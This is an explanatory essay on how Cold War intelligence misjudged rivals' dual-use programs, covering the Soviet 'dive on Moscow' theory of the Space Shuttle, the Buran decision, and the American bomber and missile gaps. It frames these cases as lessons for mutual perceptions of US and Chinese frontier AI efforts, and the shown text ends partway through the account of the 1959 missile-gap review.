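# Misreading a rival's dual-use technology as a military threat: the Cold War record and the case of frontier AI

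## What does it mean to misread a rival's dual-use program?

A misreading is a false belief about what a rival can do or plans to do, and it matters because governments build weapons in response. During the Cold War, American and Soviet officials watched each other's rockets, aircraft factories and spacecraft for signs of preparation for war, and several times they greatly overestimated those preparations. American intelligence officers predicted hundreds of missiles that the Soviet Union did not build. Soviet officials feared that the American Space Shuttle, a reusable crewed spacecraft, could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow.

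### Dual-use technology

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. A uranium enrichment plant, for example, can enrich uranium for power station fuel or for a bomb. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so an observer learns little from the label. They instead sort technologies along two dimensions.

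Distinguishability is "the relative ease of differentiating between a technology's military and civilian applications". Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes: how much the military and civilian versions differ physically, how separately they are developed, whether armed forces deploy the military version in a recognizable pattern, and how slowly an owner could convert one version into the other. Integration is a technology's "range and depth of use within military enterprises and the broader civilian economy". It is high when a technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap. Nuclear technology has low integration because it is expensive and has few uses.

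Ships and drones both have many military and civilian uses, so integration is high for both, but they differ in how easily military versions can be told from civilian ones. A warship carries large guns and heavy armor, and shipyards build it differently from a cargo ship, so an intelligence service can usually tell which one is under construction. Many military drones look the same as civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe rate drones as easy to distinguish until 2006, so this problem is fairly recent.

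Soviet missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart over time. American analysts wrote in a 1962 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE, the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question) that the Soviet space and military programs used the same boosters and launching facilities. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known open sites, and analysts could easily distinguish the two.

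Vaynman and Volpe designed the scheme to explain arms control, and they find that states almost never reached agreements on technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. The ratings are high-or-low judgments from case studies, so another scholar might well rate a borderline technology differently.

### Capability and intention

A state's capabilities are what it could do with what it has, and its intentions are what it plans to do. Abbot Smith gave the example of Britain and Iceland in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a paper for fellow CIA officers in the early Cold War. Britain could certainly conquer Iceland, and American security would suffer if it did, but American analysts ignored the possibility because the conquest would serve no British objective. Smith thought that analysts could learn to describe capabilities by something close to a scientific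 method, but that predicting what a nation would do also took "divination, and luck".

Smith also warned that most statements of capability leave out the opposition a country would face. "The USSR has the capability to launch general war" was true in his day even if such a war would have been suicide for the Soviet Union, so it would have been a mistake to read it as a forecast.

Despite this, virtually the whole American effort in collection and analysis went to capabilities, the historian Raymond Garthoff found in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Analysts more often assumed Soviet intentions than argued for a view of them. One reason is that an analyst can count silos in a photograph but has no comparable way to observe a plan. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, thinks the difficulty is permanent, and that neither a state's domestic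 character nor its behavior is a reliable guide to what it wants. Many scholars disagree and hold that great powers can reach confident conclusions about one another's intentions.

### The security dilemma and the spiral

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. John Herz coined the term in 1950, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He argued that groups with no authority above them must fear attack and so gather power, which makes other groups less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst".

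*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), the article that made the security dilemma central to the study of international politics, uses the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any rival's coast and cut off its trade. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about the German fleet, but he overlooked that Britain could seize Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel. German alarm at the British fleet was therefore not a misreading, because the fleet was dangerous to Germany whatever the British intended.

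Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether observers can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. When attack is easier and the postures look alike, even a state content with the status quo buys the same weapons as an aggressor and has reason to strike first. States can protect themselves without alarming others when defense is easier and the postures differ. Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" for a different question, whether observers can tell military use from civilian use. A neighbor may recognize a line of forts as military and still misjudge whether it is meant for attack or defense.

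Nuclear weapons reversed the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive." Each superpower relied on its ability to destroy the other's cities in retaliation to deter attack. A side that could shield its own cities would have less to fear from launching a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. Jervis therefore classed the defense of cities as offensive.

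In a spiral, one side arms, the other arms in response, and the first then arms against that response. Van Evera uses the term more broadly in *Three Types of Spirals*, for any conflict that feeds on itself, and traces only one type to the security dilemma. Land-based missiles can drive an arms spiral. One side adds ICBMs so that enough would survive an attack, but the new missiles can also hit the rival's silos, so the rival adds more and the first side is no safer than before. Jervis argued that submarine-launched missiles need not have this effect because they are poor weapons against other submarines, so one side can build them without forcing the other to respond.

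States that seek only security can end up in a spiral of competition even if none of them is mistaken about the others, and Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of that spiral. Mistakes do make the spiral worse, though, and Jervis found one in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally asked whether only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and added the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that logic, any Soviet objection to NATO was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

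### Four errors

A government can misjudge whether a rival's program is military at all, how large it is, what it is for, or how determined the rival is to use it.

When the superpowers began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators frequently asked to include the Space Shuttle in the ban. American officials regarded the Shuttle as a civilian vehicle and refused, but Vaynman and Volpe recount that they struggled to devise any way for the Soviet side to check. Jervis observed that a facility with no commercial value alarms rivals because they conclude that its owner can only want it for military reasons. He added that this inference can be wrong, since the builders may simply have misjudged the market.

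Analysts can also misjudge the size of a rival's program. In December 1957 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union might have up to 500 ICBMs by the middle of 1961, but it had four. ICBMs and bombers are plainly weapons, so the errors concerned their number and the purpose behind the build-up, which analysts took to be an all-out drive for superiority. These cases resemble dual-use ones in their evidence. Analysts had few direct counts, so they reasoned partly from what they supposed Soviet factories could produce and from space launches, above all that of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. They sometimes guessed too low as well. Garthoff lists the Soviet medium bomber force among their underestimates for 1954 to 1957.

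Misreading a program's purpose usually means mistaking defense for attack. In 1932 German representatives complained that France's border forts were offensive because forts close to a frontier can shelter an attacking army. France did not use its forts that way, but the suspicion was not absurd in principle. In 1936 the German foreign minister explained that once Germany had fortified its western border, France could no longer march in, and the countries of Central Europe would have to rethink their foreign policies. Germany's fortifications would free it to threaten its eastern neighbors. The same question of purpose arose over the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program of the 1980s.

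Errors about resolve concern a rival's willingness to fight. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, CIA analysts wrote that the Soviet Union was "vigorously and intensively preparing" for possible hostilities with the United States. In December the intelligence agencies warned that Soviet leaders might already have decided on general war. They did not conclude until January 1952 that a deliberate Soviet attack was unlikely that year. The CIA analysts were also wrong in August 1950 about the size of the Soviet arsenal, crediting the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs available for use against the United States when it had no stockpile of ready weapons.

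### Uncertainty, worst cases and exaggeration

A government that admits it cannot tell whether a rival's program is military has not misread it. In 1963 American analysts wrote that a plutonium weapons program was, in its early stages, "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". That was a correct account of what an outsider could tell, and it would stay correct even if every program they were watching turned out to be peaceful. A CIA paper on analytic failure, *Why Bad Things Happen*, notes that critics who know the outcome overestimate how well they would have done and underestimate how ambiguous the information was. The fair test of an estimate is therefore whether the evidence supported it at the time.

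A worst-case estimate describes the most dangerous plausible threat, which may be far from the most likely one. It is a legitimate planning tool, but it becomes a misreading when somebody takes it for a forecast, which is likely if it isn't clearly marked. American analysts often leaned toward such estimates in the 1950s because, Garthoff explains, they thought an underestimate could bring defeat and an overestimate would bring only too much insurance. Between 1946 and 1952 they repeatedly described a Soviet force that could attack the West in a year and a half or two years, and they kept pushing the date back. Their belief that overestimates did little harm was doubtful. Garthoff points out that analysts almost never considered that Soviet programs might be reactions to American ones. If they were, the extra American weapons could help create the threat they were meant to insure against.

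Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival reasons and sets priorities as one's own side does. The textbook case is the estimate of 19 September 1962, in which American analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to place strategic missiles in Cuba. They expected Soviet leaders to see that missiles might provoke an American invasion, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had calculated that missiles already in working order would prevent one. Sherman Kent (1964), who had headed the analysts' office, defended them in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*: "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake." Michael Douglas Smith (2007) replied in a CIA review, *The Perils of Analysis*, that the analysts' picture of a Soviet decision-maker was in essence "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". He added that they had apparently never tested their assumption that Moscow knew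 how angry Americans were about Fidel Castro's revolution. Mirror-imaging led the analysts to underestimate the threat in this case, so the term should not be treated as a synonym for alarmism.

An official who publicly announces a threat that he privately thinks is small misleads his audience but holds no false belief himself. It can be impossible to tell from the speech alone whether he believes it. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had largely disarmed, had an obvious interest in calling French forts offensive in 1932, whether or not its delegates believed it. Secret estimates are better evidence of belief because analysts wrote them for their own government, but pressure can distort them too. In April 1950 CIA analysts judged that even 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau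 all dissented, and two months later the CIA dropped the judgment under pressure. The June text records what the agencies could agree on, and the CIA's own analysts may still have thought the threat was smaller than it stated.

How often have suspicions of a rival's program been right? When they were wrong, why did able people hold them, and how did they lead to weapons? The same questions now apply to frontier AI programs in the United States and China, meaning the efforts of companies and states to build the most capable general-purpose AI models. If officials in those countries could make the same mistake, what would make it less likely?

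## Why did the Soviet Union conclude that the Space Shuttle was a weapon?

President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in January 1972. Its winged orbiter would carry cargo into space and glide back to a runway. NASA, the American civilian space agency, expected it to replace nearly all American single-use rockets. Soviet specialists read the published plans and could not find an economic justification for the Shuttle. They concluded that its stated purpose was a cover story and looked for a military one.

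### The economics

NASA announced that the Shuttle would fly 60 times a year. In a 1995 interview quoted in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the leading Soviet space research institute, TsNIIMash, explained why this alarmed his staff. American disposable rockets were lifting less than 150 tons a year into orbit, and the Shuttle was going to lift 1,770. It was also going to bring back 820 tons a year, when the Americans had been bringing back nothing. NASA promised to cut launch costs tenfold, but TsNIIMash calculated that the Shuttle would save no money. Mozzhorin said the program "clearly had a focused military goal".

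Sixty flights would lift 1,770 tons only if each carried the Shuttle's maximum load of 29.5 tons. Mozzhorin was treating what the fleet could lift as what the Americans planned to lift.

Two mathematicians at the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, also found that the Shuttle would not save money. The Space Review's *Target Moscow* sets out their reasoning. NASA estimated the cost of launching a kilogram at $350 to $500 on the Shuttle, compared with $2,000 to $3,000 on an Atlas or Titan II rocket and $500 on the Saturn V Moon rocket. But about two thirds of the mass that the Shuttle placed in orbit was the orbiter itself. A disposable rocket of similar size and power could therefore carry about three times the payload.

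The Soviet specialists were right about the cost. The Shuttle flew a little over 130 missions in 30 years, a total the announced schedule would have reached in just over two years. But they wrongly assumed that NASA must understand the cost too. As The Space Review puts it, "the Americans were lying to themselves". The program also had domestic motives, such as jobs in California, that American publications discussed openly.

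### One orbit from Vandenberg

The US Air Force wanted the Shuttle to be able to take off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, circle the Earth once over the poles and land back at the base. That takes a large cross-range, the distance a returning spacecraft can travel sideways from the line of its orbit.

The orbit keeps almost the same orientation in space while the Earth turns beneath it. A low orbit takes about 90 minutes, in which the Earth turns about 22.5 degrees. At Vandenberg's latitude of nearly 35 degrees north, that moves the base about 2,060 km to the east. To land there after one orbit, the Shuttle has to make up that distance as it glides down. The Air Force required it to be able to make up about 1,100 nautical miles, or 2,040 km. A capsule without wings can make up only 200 to 500 km, so it has to stay in orbit until the Earth's rotation brings the base back under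 its path.

NASA's *The Flight of STS-1* gives the military reason for requiring the Shuttle to glide far sideways. The Air Force wanted to deploy a reconnaissance satellite, retrieve a stray spacecraft or even capture an enemy satellite, then land "after only one orbit to escape Soviet detection". A secret single-orbit military flight was therefore a real American idea. *Manned Space Flights Over the Soviet Union, MOL/STS* (1971), an internal memorandum from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, gives a milder account. In it, a staff officer reports being told that the main reasons were crew safety and flexibility in choosing orbits. The two accounts are compatible, since a craft that can glide further sideways also gives a crew in trouble more chances to reach a runway.

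### The "dive on Moscow"

In early 1975 Okhotsimsky asked Sikharulidze to work out what the Shuttle was for. Their director, Mstislav Keldysh, who was also president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, doubted that one man could do it when tens of thousands of people in the space industry had failed. Sikharulidze (2017) recalls in his memoir, *Космические встречи* ("Space Encounters"), that his colleagues in industry were asking why the Americans wanted to put 29.5 tons into orbit. He thought it would be hard to find the right answer that way, so he asked in which phase of flight the Shuttle did better than an ordinary rocket.

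He found that the Shuttle had no great advantage over disposable rockets during launch. In orbit it was worse, because the heavy orbiter could change its speed by only about 190 meters per second, compared with more than 2 km per second for an upper stage on a disposable rocket. It was better only during descent, because of its cross-range. Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze inferred that the Shuttle was meant to fly single orbits from Vandenberg, because that was what it did best. They considered the innocent explanation that the cross-range would let a crew circle the Earth once and land if it failed to reach a stable orbit, but set it aside because the Air Force, not NASA, had asked for the capability.

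The payload figures seemed to confirm the inference. The Shuttle had to be able to land with 14.5 tons on board, exactly the load it could carry from Vandenberg into one of the near-polar orbits. The two men concluded that a military load had determined the Shuttle's size, and that its larger capacity from Florida was a by-product.

The Soviets then plotted the Shuttle's routes from Vandenberg and calculated that any of the planned launch directions would take it over Eastern Europe or the Soviet Union on its first orbit. It would cross the Pacific and approach Europe or Asia from the south, while most Soviet early-warning systems faced north.

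In the attack they worked out, the orbiter fires its engines to leave orbit and enters the atmosphere 17 minutes later, at an altitude of 110 km and a latitude of 30 degrees north. Four minutes later, at 67 km and 47 degrees north, it releases a bomb that reaches Moscow in three to four minutes. A cloud of ionized gas that blocks radio waves surrounds both the orbiter and the bomb, making them harder to detect. The orbiter rolls so that its wings lift it out of the dive, and its engines add the 200 meters per second it needs to get home. It then descends gradually to Vandenberg over about 35 minutes.

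Efraim Akim, a colleague who helped promote the study, later compared those three to four minutes with the ten that a missile fired from a submarine off the coast would need. The comparison leaves out most of the Shuttle's flight, which would take 70 to 80 minutes from launch to target, about twice as long as an ICBM's. The attack would therefore have depended on Soviet commanders not recognizing it.

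Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze expected the Shuttle to fly mostly single-orbit reconnaissance patrols, which could also "exert pressure" on the Soviet Union, rather than bombing missions. They thought that ICBMs would remain the chief means of nuclear attack.

### What was wrong with the study

The orbiter could not have dropped the bomb because its cargo bay opened at the top and the crew could not open the doors during reentry. The Space Review points out that Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze never addressed this.

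The two mathematicians also relied on a mistranslation. In 1974, the American president's report to Congress on the space program described the Defense Department as an important future user of the Shuttle, which they read as the main potential user. Sikharulidze was still using the mistranslated phrase in 2017. The error was smaller than it may sound, because the summary of testimony by Congress's auditors in LegiStorm's *The Space Transportation System* calls NASA and the Defense Department "the two expected principal users". But the mathematicians dismissed the large civilian half of the program. European companies were already building a science laboratory to fly in the Shuttle's cargo bay, and the mathematicians' study treated such missions as "good cover".

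The third error concerned two NASA mission profiles, 3A and 3B, that Sikharulidze and Okhotsimsky found in a British magazine. Both were single-orbit flights from Vandenberg, 3A to deliver a satellite and 3B to retrieve one. Sikharulidze and Okhotsimsky wrongly believed that 3A would pass over Moscow. The planners had designed both flights to miss the Soviet Union. According to the NRO memorandum, Shuttle planners in 1971 were also plotting "expensive dog leg maneuvers" to keep launches away from Soviet territory. The missions did have a military purpose, however. Day, in *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle*, notes that 3B was to bring home 11,340 kg, the mass of a secret American reconnaissance satellite called HEXAGON.

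Sikharulidze's own career probably influenced what he saw. He specialized in atmospheric reentry and had helped plan how Soviet lunar capsules would skip off the upper atmosphere on their return, a path that resembles the dive on Moscow. He had also worked on the mathematics of a Soviet "global missile", which would put a warhead into a low orbit and bring it down on a target before it completed one orbit. The Soviet Union tested a weapon of this kind in the late 1960s and early 1970s. He was therefore attributing to the Americans a weapon much like one his own side had built, which is a form of mirror-imaging.

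He also describes a period when a surprise attack seemed realistic. American missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, and American engineers were working on warheads that could steer around defenses. This background makes the suspicion easier to understand, but the argument about the Shuttle is still flawed.

### How Soviet officials received it

Keldysh set aside half an hour for the briefing in March 1976 and stayed for two and a half hours. By Sikharulidze's account, Keldysh suggested that Moscow could announce it would treat any orbiter passing overhead as an act of aggression. Sikharulidze objected that nobody could tell an attack from a routine scientific flight. Keldysh signed the study and added about ten senior officials to the list of recipients.

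Most readers approved, including a deputy minister responsible for rockets and the general who commanded Soviet military space forces, but Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky called it nonsense. He led the design of the Soviet shuttle's airframe and had earlier led work on Spiral, a small Soviet spaceplane that never reached space, so he may have understood winged spacecraft better than anyone else who read it. After an hour of argument, he proposed that they stop quarrelling and cooperate.

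Mozzhorin's researchers at TsNIIMash thought instead that the Americans wanted to test large laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit, for use against missiles thousands of kilometers away. They argued that engineers could test such weapons properly only in space and would have to bring them down repeatedly for modification, which would explain why the Shuttle had to be able to land with some 14 tons on board. Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze thought the Shuttle needed this capacity to bring reconnaissance equipment back after each patrol. The requirement was consistent with both theories, and also with the plain explanation that NASA and the Air Force wanted to retrieve satellites.

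Sikharulidze went on collecting evidence for his view. In November 1976 he read that an American company had studied using the orbiter to test warheads, with a range at Poker Flat in Alaska as the target. He thought it significant that Poker Flat was at roughly the same latitude as Moscow, but it is in fact more than nine degrees further north. Decades later Vyacheslav Filin, a former deputy chief designer of the Energia rocket, claimed that a Shuttle had dived over Moscow. There is no evidence for this, but Sikharulidze took the claim seriously enough to argue in his memoir that the maneuver was feasible.

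### The decision to build Buran

Many histories say the study of the dive led the Soviet Union to build its own shuttle, Buran. The best-known version comes from Boris Gubanov, the chief designer of Buran and its rocket, who wrote in 1998 that Keldysh reported the findings to the Communist Party's Central Committee and that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, ordered countermeasures as a result.

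The institute's study could not have prompted the decision to build Buran, because the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers had already approved the programme in a decree of 17 February 1976. The institute printed the first version of the study on 26 February, and Keldysh signed it on 24 March. Gubanov became chief designer only in 1982. Emil Popov, an official who attended many of the meetings that led to the decision, told the historian Bart Hendrickx in 2005 that the study had played no part. Sikharulidze's own memoir fits this order, since he recalls Keldysh asking at the March briefing how work on the Soviet reusable system was going.

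The confusion lasted partly because the decree stayed secret until 2004. The decree did not name the Shuttle, but its first objective was to counter the efforts of "the likely adversary" to expand the military use of space. The craft was also meant to support research on space weapons based on "known and new physical principles", a description that would cover lasers and particle beams. Its other purposes included servicing satellites and carrying cosmonauts to space stations. The Ministry of Defense was to set the technical specifications, and the craft had to be able to launch 30 tons, almost exactly the Shuttle's capacity, and return 20.

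In June 1974 TsNIIMash and five other institutes concluded that a system like the Shuttle made little economic sense for the Soviet Union. By the middle of 1975 such a system was nevertheless at the center of Soviet plans for crewed spaceflight, apparently because leaders thought strategic parity required it. They seem to have chosen to match an American capability before their experts agreed on what it was for. At the March briefing, five weeks after the decree, Sikharulidze was still advising Keldysh that the Soviet side should first define the tasks its craft would perform.

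Once Buran was approved, the study could help justify it. The historian Asif Siddiqi thinks it strengthened senior officials' commitment after the fact. Sikharulidze writes only that the need for Buran "was confirmed" after Keldysh described the threat to the Defense Council, which decided major security questions. In September 1978 a Central Committee official had Sikharulidze help write a page and a half on the subject for Brezhnev.

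This account rests largely on memoirs by people with reputations to protect. KGB and Soviet military intelligence files are still closed, so historians do not know whether spies supported or contradicted the engineers.

Buran consumed a large share of the Soviet space budget for about a decade. It flew once, on 15 November 1988, circling the Earth twice without a crew and landing automatically in a strong crosswind. Its Energia rocket had flown once before, in May 1987, with a test craft for a laser weapon. *Barbarian in space*, by Day and Kennedy, recounts that the craft did not reach orbit. The Buran program ended in 1992.

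### What was true in the suspicion

The Soviet analysts were right that the Pentagon had shaped the Shuttle. The Air Force had set the cross-range requirement, wanted single-orbit polar flights, and planned to launch satellites from Vandenberg. American officials did not hide the military role. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, told Congress in March 1978 that the Shuttle would meet all national needs in space, "both civil and defense" (House Committee on Appropriations, *Space Shuttle Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1979*, 1978). Because the Shuttle was meant to replace almost every other rocket, it had to carry spy satellites too. The Soviet request to cover the Shuttle in the 1978 talks on anti-satellite weapons also had some basis, since the Air Force had considered using it to capture an enemy satellite. The analysts were wrong to believe that the Shuttle was a bomber or a platform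 for testing lasers, and that its civilian work was a disguise.

American officials foresaw some of the alarm. In February 1978 William Perry, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, wrote to object to a draft report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency. The draft recommended launching every Shuttle from Florida and dropping the Vandenberg site. Perry warned that Shuttles launched north from Florida into polar orbit would climb over the Soviet Union and resemble American ICBMs on radar. He thought routine launches of this kind could lead to "adverse Soviet reactions", and that if a Shuttle broke up on the way, "a severe Soviet response cannot be discounted".

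Perry was defending a site that would cost about $1 billion, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but the State Department had raised the same concern. GAO's final report, *A Second Launch Site for the Shuttle* (1978), still called the need for Vandenberg questionable and suggested that Congress might have to find out how serious the State Department's worry was.

Launching south from Vandenberg avoided the flights that Perry feared would look like a missile attack, but Soviet analysts saw the same launches as the way to approach Moscow from its undefended side. No Shuttle ever flew from Vandenberg, but Soviet suspicion persisted. When the first Shuttle flew from Florida in April 1981, The Press' *Shuttle worries Russia* (1981) reported that the Soviet press had accused the United States of trying to turn space into a battle arena. Brezhnev called for a cosmos "free of weapons of any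 kind" without naming the Shuttle.

### The same suspicion in reverse

American analysts also misjudged Buran. In the late 1970s their satellites photographed a huge launch site under construction in Kazakhstan, and from its size they estimated that the new rocket, Energia, would have a thrust of 42,300 to 44,600 kilonewtons. Its actual thrust was about 29,000. The Space Review's *The sounds of distant thunder* explains that the site was at first a test stand, built strong enough to hold down a whole rocket while its engines fired for as long as they would in flight.

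In December 1984 the Soviet Union flew a small uncrewed craft that American experts took for a scale model of its shuttle. ABC News asked whether the full-size version would be a weapon (transcript in the CIA's *USSR/Space/Jennings*, 1984). John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, answered that nobody who wanted an advanced anti-satellite weapon would build such a craft. Military analysts replied that any spacecraft of this kind could carry weapons, whatever its designers intended.

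That reply applies equally to the spaceplanes flying now. The X-37B, a small uncrewed American craft that first flew in 2010, lands on a runway as the Shuttle did, and the US Space Force announces some of its experiments but keeps others secret. In 2021 Yan Novikov, the head of the Russian missile manufacturer Almaz-Antey, said that the X-37B could carry nuclear warheads. For the mission that began in August 2025, the Space Force announced tests of laser communications and a quantum navigation sensor. China has flown a reusable spacecraft since 2020 and describes the flights as work toward the peaceful use of space, but gives few details. Western trackers have watched it release objects in orbit, which could be practice for servicing satellites or for attacking them.

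## How did the United States come to believe in a bomber gap and a missile gap?

Unlike the Soviet analysts who misjudged the purpose of the Space Shuttle, American analysts in the 1950s knew what Soviet bombers and intercontinental missiles were for, but they greatly overestimated how many there would be. From 1955 to 1957 they forecast 700 to 800 heavy bombers. Garthoff puts the real peak at 150, plus about 50 fitted out as refueling tankers. They then overestimated Soviet intercontinental missiles by an even wider margin. Politicians and journalists called the supposed Soviet lead the "bomber gap" and later the "missile gap".

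### Counting bombers by floor space

Washington worried about the Bison, a Soviet jet bomber that seemed nearly a match for the American B-52. The Soviet Union built all its Bisons at the Fili plant in Moscow. Air attachés at the American embassy could not enter the plant, but they could watch new bombers take off. Each one flew to a nearby base and never came back, so the attachés could easily tell departures from arrivals.

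A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, reconstructs how US Air Force intelligence estimated Soviet bomber production. Analysts took the Fili plant's floor space from German reconnaissance photographs of the Second World War, added the annexes that the attachés reported, and worked out how many bombers an efficient factory could build in that space. They then applied the "learning curve", a rule that American aircraft companies used to predict how output rises over time. They also assumed that Fili ran two shifts and that a second plant would open once Fili reached its peak. On these assumptions, the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s.

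All of this described what the Soviet Union could build. The analysts treated it as what the Soviet Union would build because they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy the main military and urban targets in the United States. American targeting studies had found that this would take something like 500 bombers, so 500 became a Soviet "requirement". The factory calculation seemed to confirm this requirement, which in turn made the calculation's generous assumptions look sensible.

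Economists at the CIA found the error in the Air Force's estimate of Bison production. Edward Proctor's division estimated Soviet military spending, so it had access to the data on bomber production. The economists knew from other industries that serial numbers can show when a factory made a product. Bombers had tail numbers, which the attachés sometimes photographed with long-range lenses. The Air Force assumed that the Fili factory built Bisons in batches of ten. The economists found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Another set of numbers gave the date of manufacture. The gap between numbers 24 and 31 was about as long as the gap between 22 and 24, so Fili had probably not had time to build six aircraft between 24 and 31. The batches were therefore of five, and output was half what the Air Force supposed.

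The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh the other evidence. The objection was reasonable, since the economists were arguing from aircraft that nobody had seen, but the economists were right.

### The air show of July 1955

Many accounts blame the bomber gap on a Soviet trick at the annual Aviation Day on 13 July 1955. American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers flying past, in a group of ten and then two groups of nine, and Air Force analysts assumed the Soviet Union had built about twice that many. According to these accounts, the same aircraft kept circling back out of sight and flying past again.

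The historian Timothy Naftali told the story of the repeated flypast as fact at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) says the same ten bombers passed six times, which would make 60 sightings instead of 28. A CIA history, *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, reports only that people "subsequently attributed" the error to deception. Kaplan writes that some analysts came up with the idea of a repeated flypast years later and that nobody has ever confirmed it. Groups of ten, nine and nine would fit one formation passing three times, but they would also fit 28 separate aircraft, perhaps every Bison then flying.

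Even if the trick happened, it explains little, because the forecast came from the floor-space calculation and the supposed requirement. The attachés' count only seemed to confirm the forecast. American agencies also considered at the time that they might be being deceived, and they examined their own figures for heavy bombers in a study titled *Soviet Capabilities for Deception*.

### What the U-2 changed

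The U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, first crossed the Soviet Union in July 1956. The Air Force was then claiming that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. According to a CIA (1992) history of the U-2, interpreters found none at the nine long-range bomber bases photographed that month. Because of these photographs, the White House refused the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s to "catch up".

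The same history credits the photographs with ending the controversy, but official forecasts came down much more slowly. The president's son and aide, John Eisenhower, compared the annual estimates in a memorandum to Andrew Goodpaster, the White House staff secretary. In the 1957 estimate, the agencies still expected 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960, and they did not cut the figure to between 100 and 200 until the 1958 estimate. The photographs of bases without Bisons showed that the force was small in 1956, but they could not show how many bombers the factories would build over the next four years.

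Secrecy slowed the correction too. Many CIA analysts lacked the clearance to see U-2 photographs. In November 1956 the CIA began issuing lower production figures without naming the source. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money, or that the White House had lowered the new ones to limit spending.

The economists' case was gaining support, but Dulles hesitated to drop the Air Force's estimate because the Air Force supplied nearly all his data on Soviet bombers. According to Kaplan, the launch of the first Soviet satellite finally settled the matter. Analysts could now suppose that the Soviet Union had shifted its effort from bombers to missiles, so they did not have to ask whether the missing bombers meant they had misjudged its aims.

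### One rocket with two uses

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first ICBM, the R-7, which American analysts called the SS-6. On 4 October the same type of rocket put Sputnik into orbit. The rocket's military and civilian uses were therefore very hard to tell apart, which Vaynman and Volpe call low distinguishability.

Howard Stoertz, who joined the staff that drafted the National Intelligence Estimates in 1956, described Sputnik's effect on the analysts in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986). They had expected a Soviet satellite at about that time, but they were impressed by the burst of missile tests around it and by the use of an ICBM to launch it. The United States had largely kept its satellite and missile programs apart, whereas Soviet engineers could apply what they learned in one program to the other.

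Before Sputnik, US intelligence agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. After Sputnik, they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and forecast up to 500 missiles by mid-1961.

Kaplan thinks Air Force intelligence kept the number 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Stoertz remembered instead that analysts picked round numbers, 100 and 500, and asked how soon the Soviet Union could have that many ICBMs. In both accounts, nobody had seen a deployed missile. If Stoertz is right, the estimate described the fastest possible build-up, and people took it for the likely one.

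In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann writes that people compared the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build.

### Were the tests for war or for space?

By the summer of 1958 American radars had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, and then the tests stopped for a long time. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas ICBM, saw that this did not fit the forecast. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for service, so he concluded that the CIA was missing tests. In August 1958 he and Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, told Dulles so. Dulles had a committee investigate, but it found no extra tests and guessed that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range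 missiles as well. Over the following months, CIA analysts concluded instead that the forecast was too high.

In August 1959 Dulles put the question to a group of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The members included the head of the Navy's program for Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and William Perry, the future under secretary who would warn about Shuttle launches from Florida. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a secret CIA history by Parkinson and Potter from the early 1970s, the panel had to answer what priority the Soviet Union gave the ICBM, whether it could already have some ready to fire, whether it was testing a second type, whether there was any evidence of production or deployment, and whether American intelligence would detect such evidence if it existed. Another question, about dual use, was whether the Soviet Union was putting space flight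 ahead of the ICBM, so that many of the supposed missile tests were really trials of space rockets.

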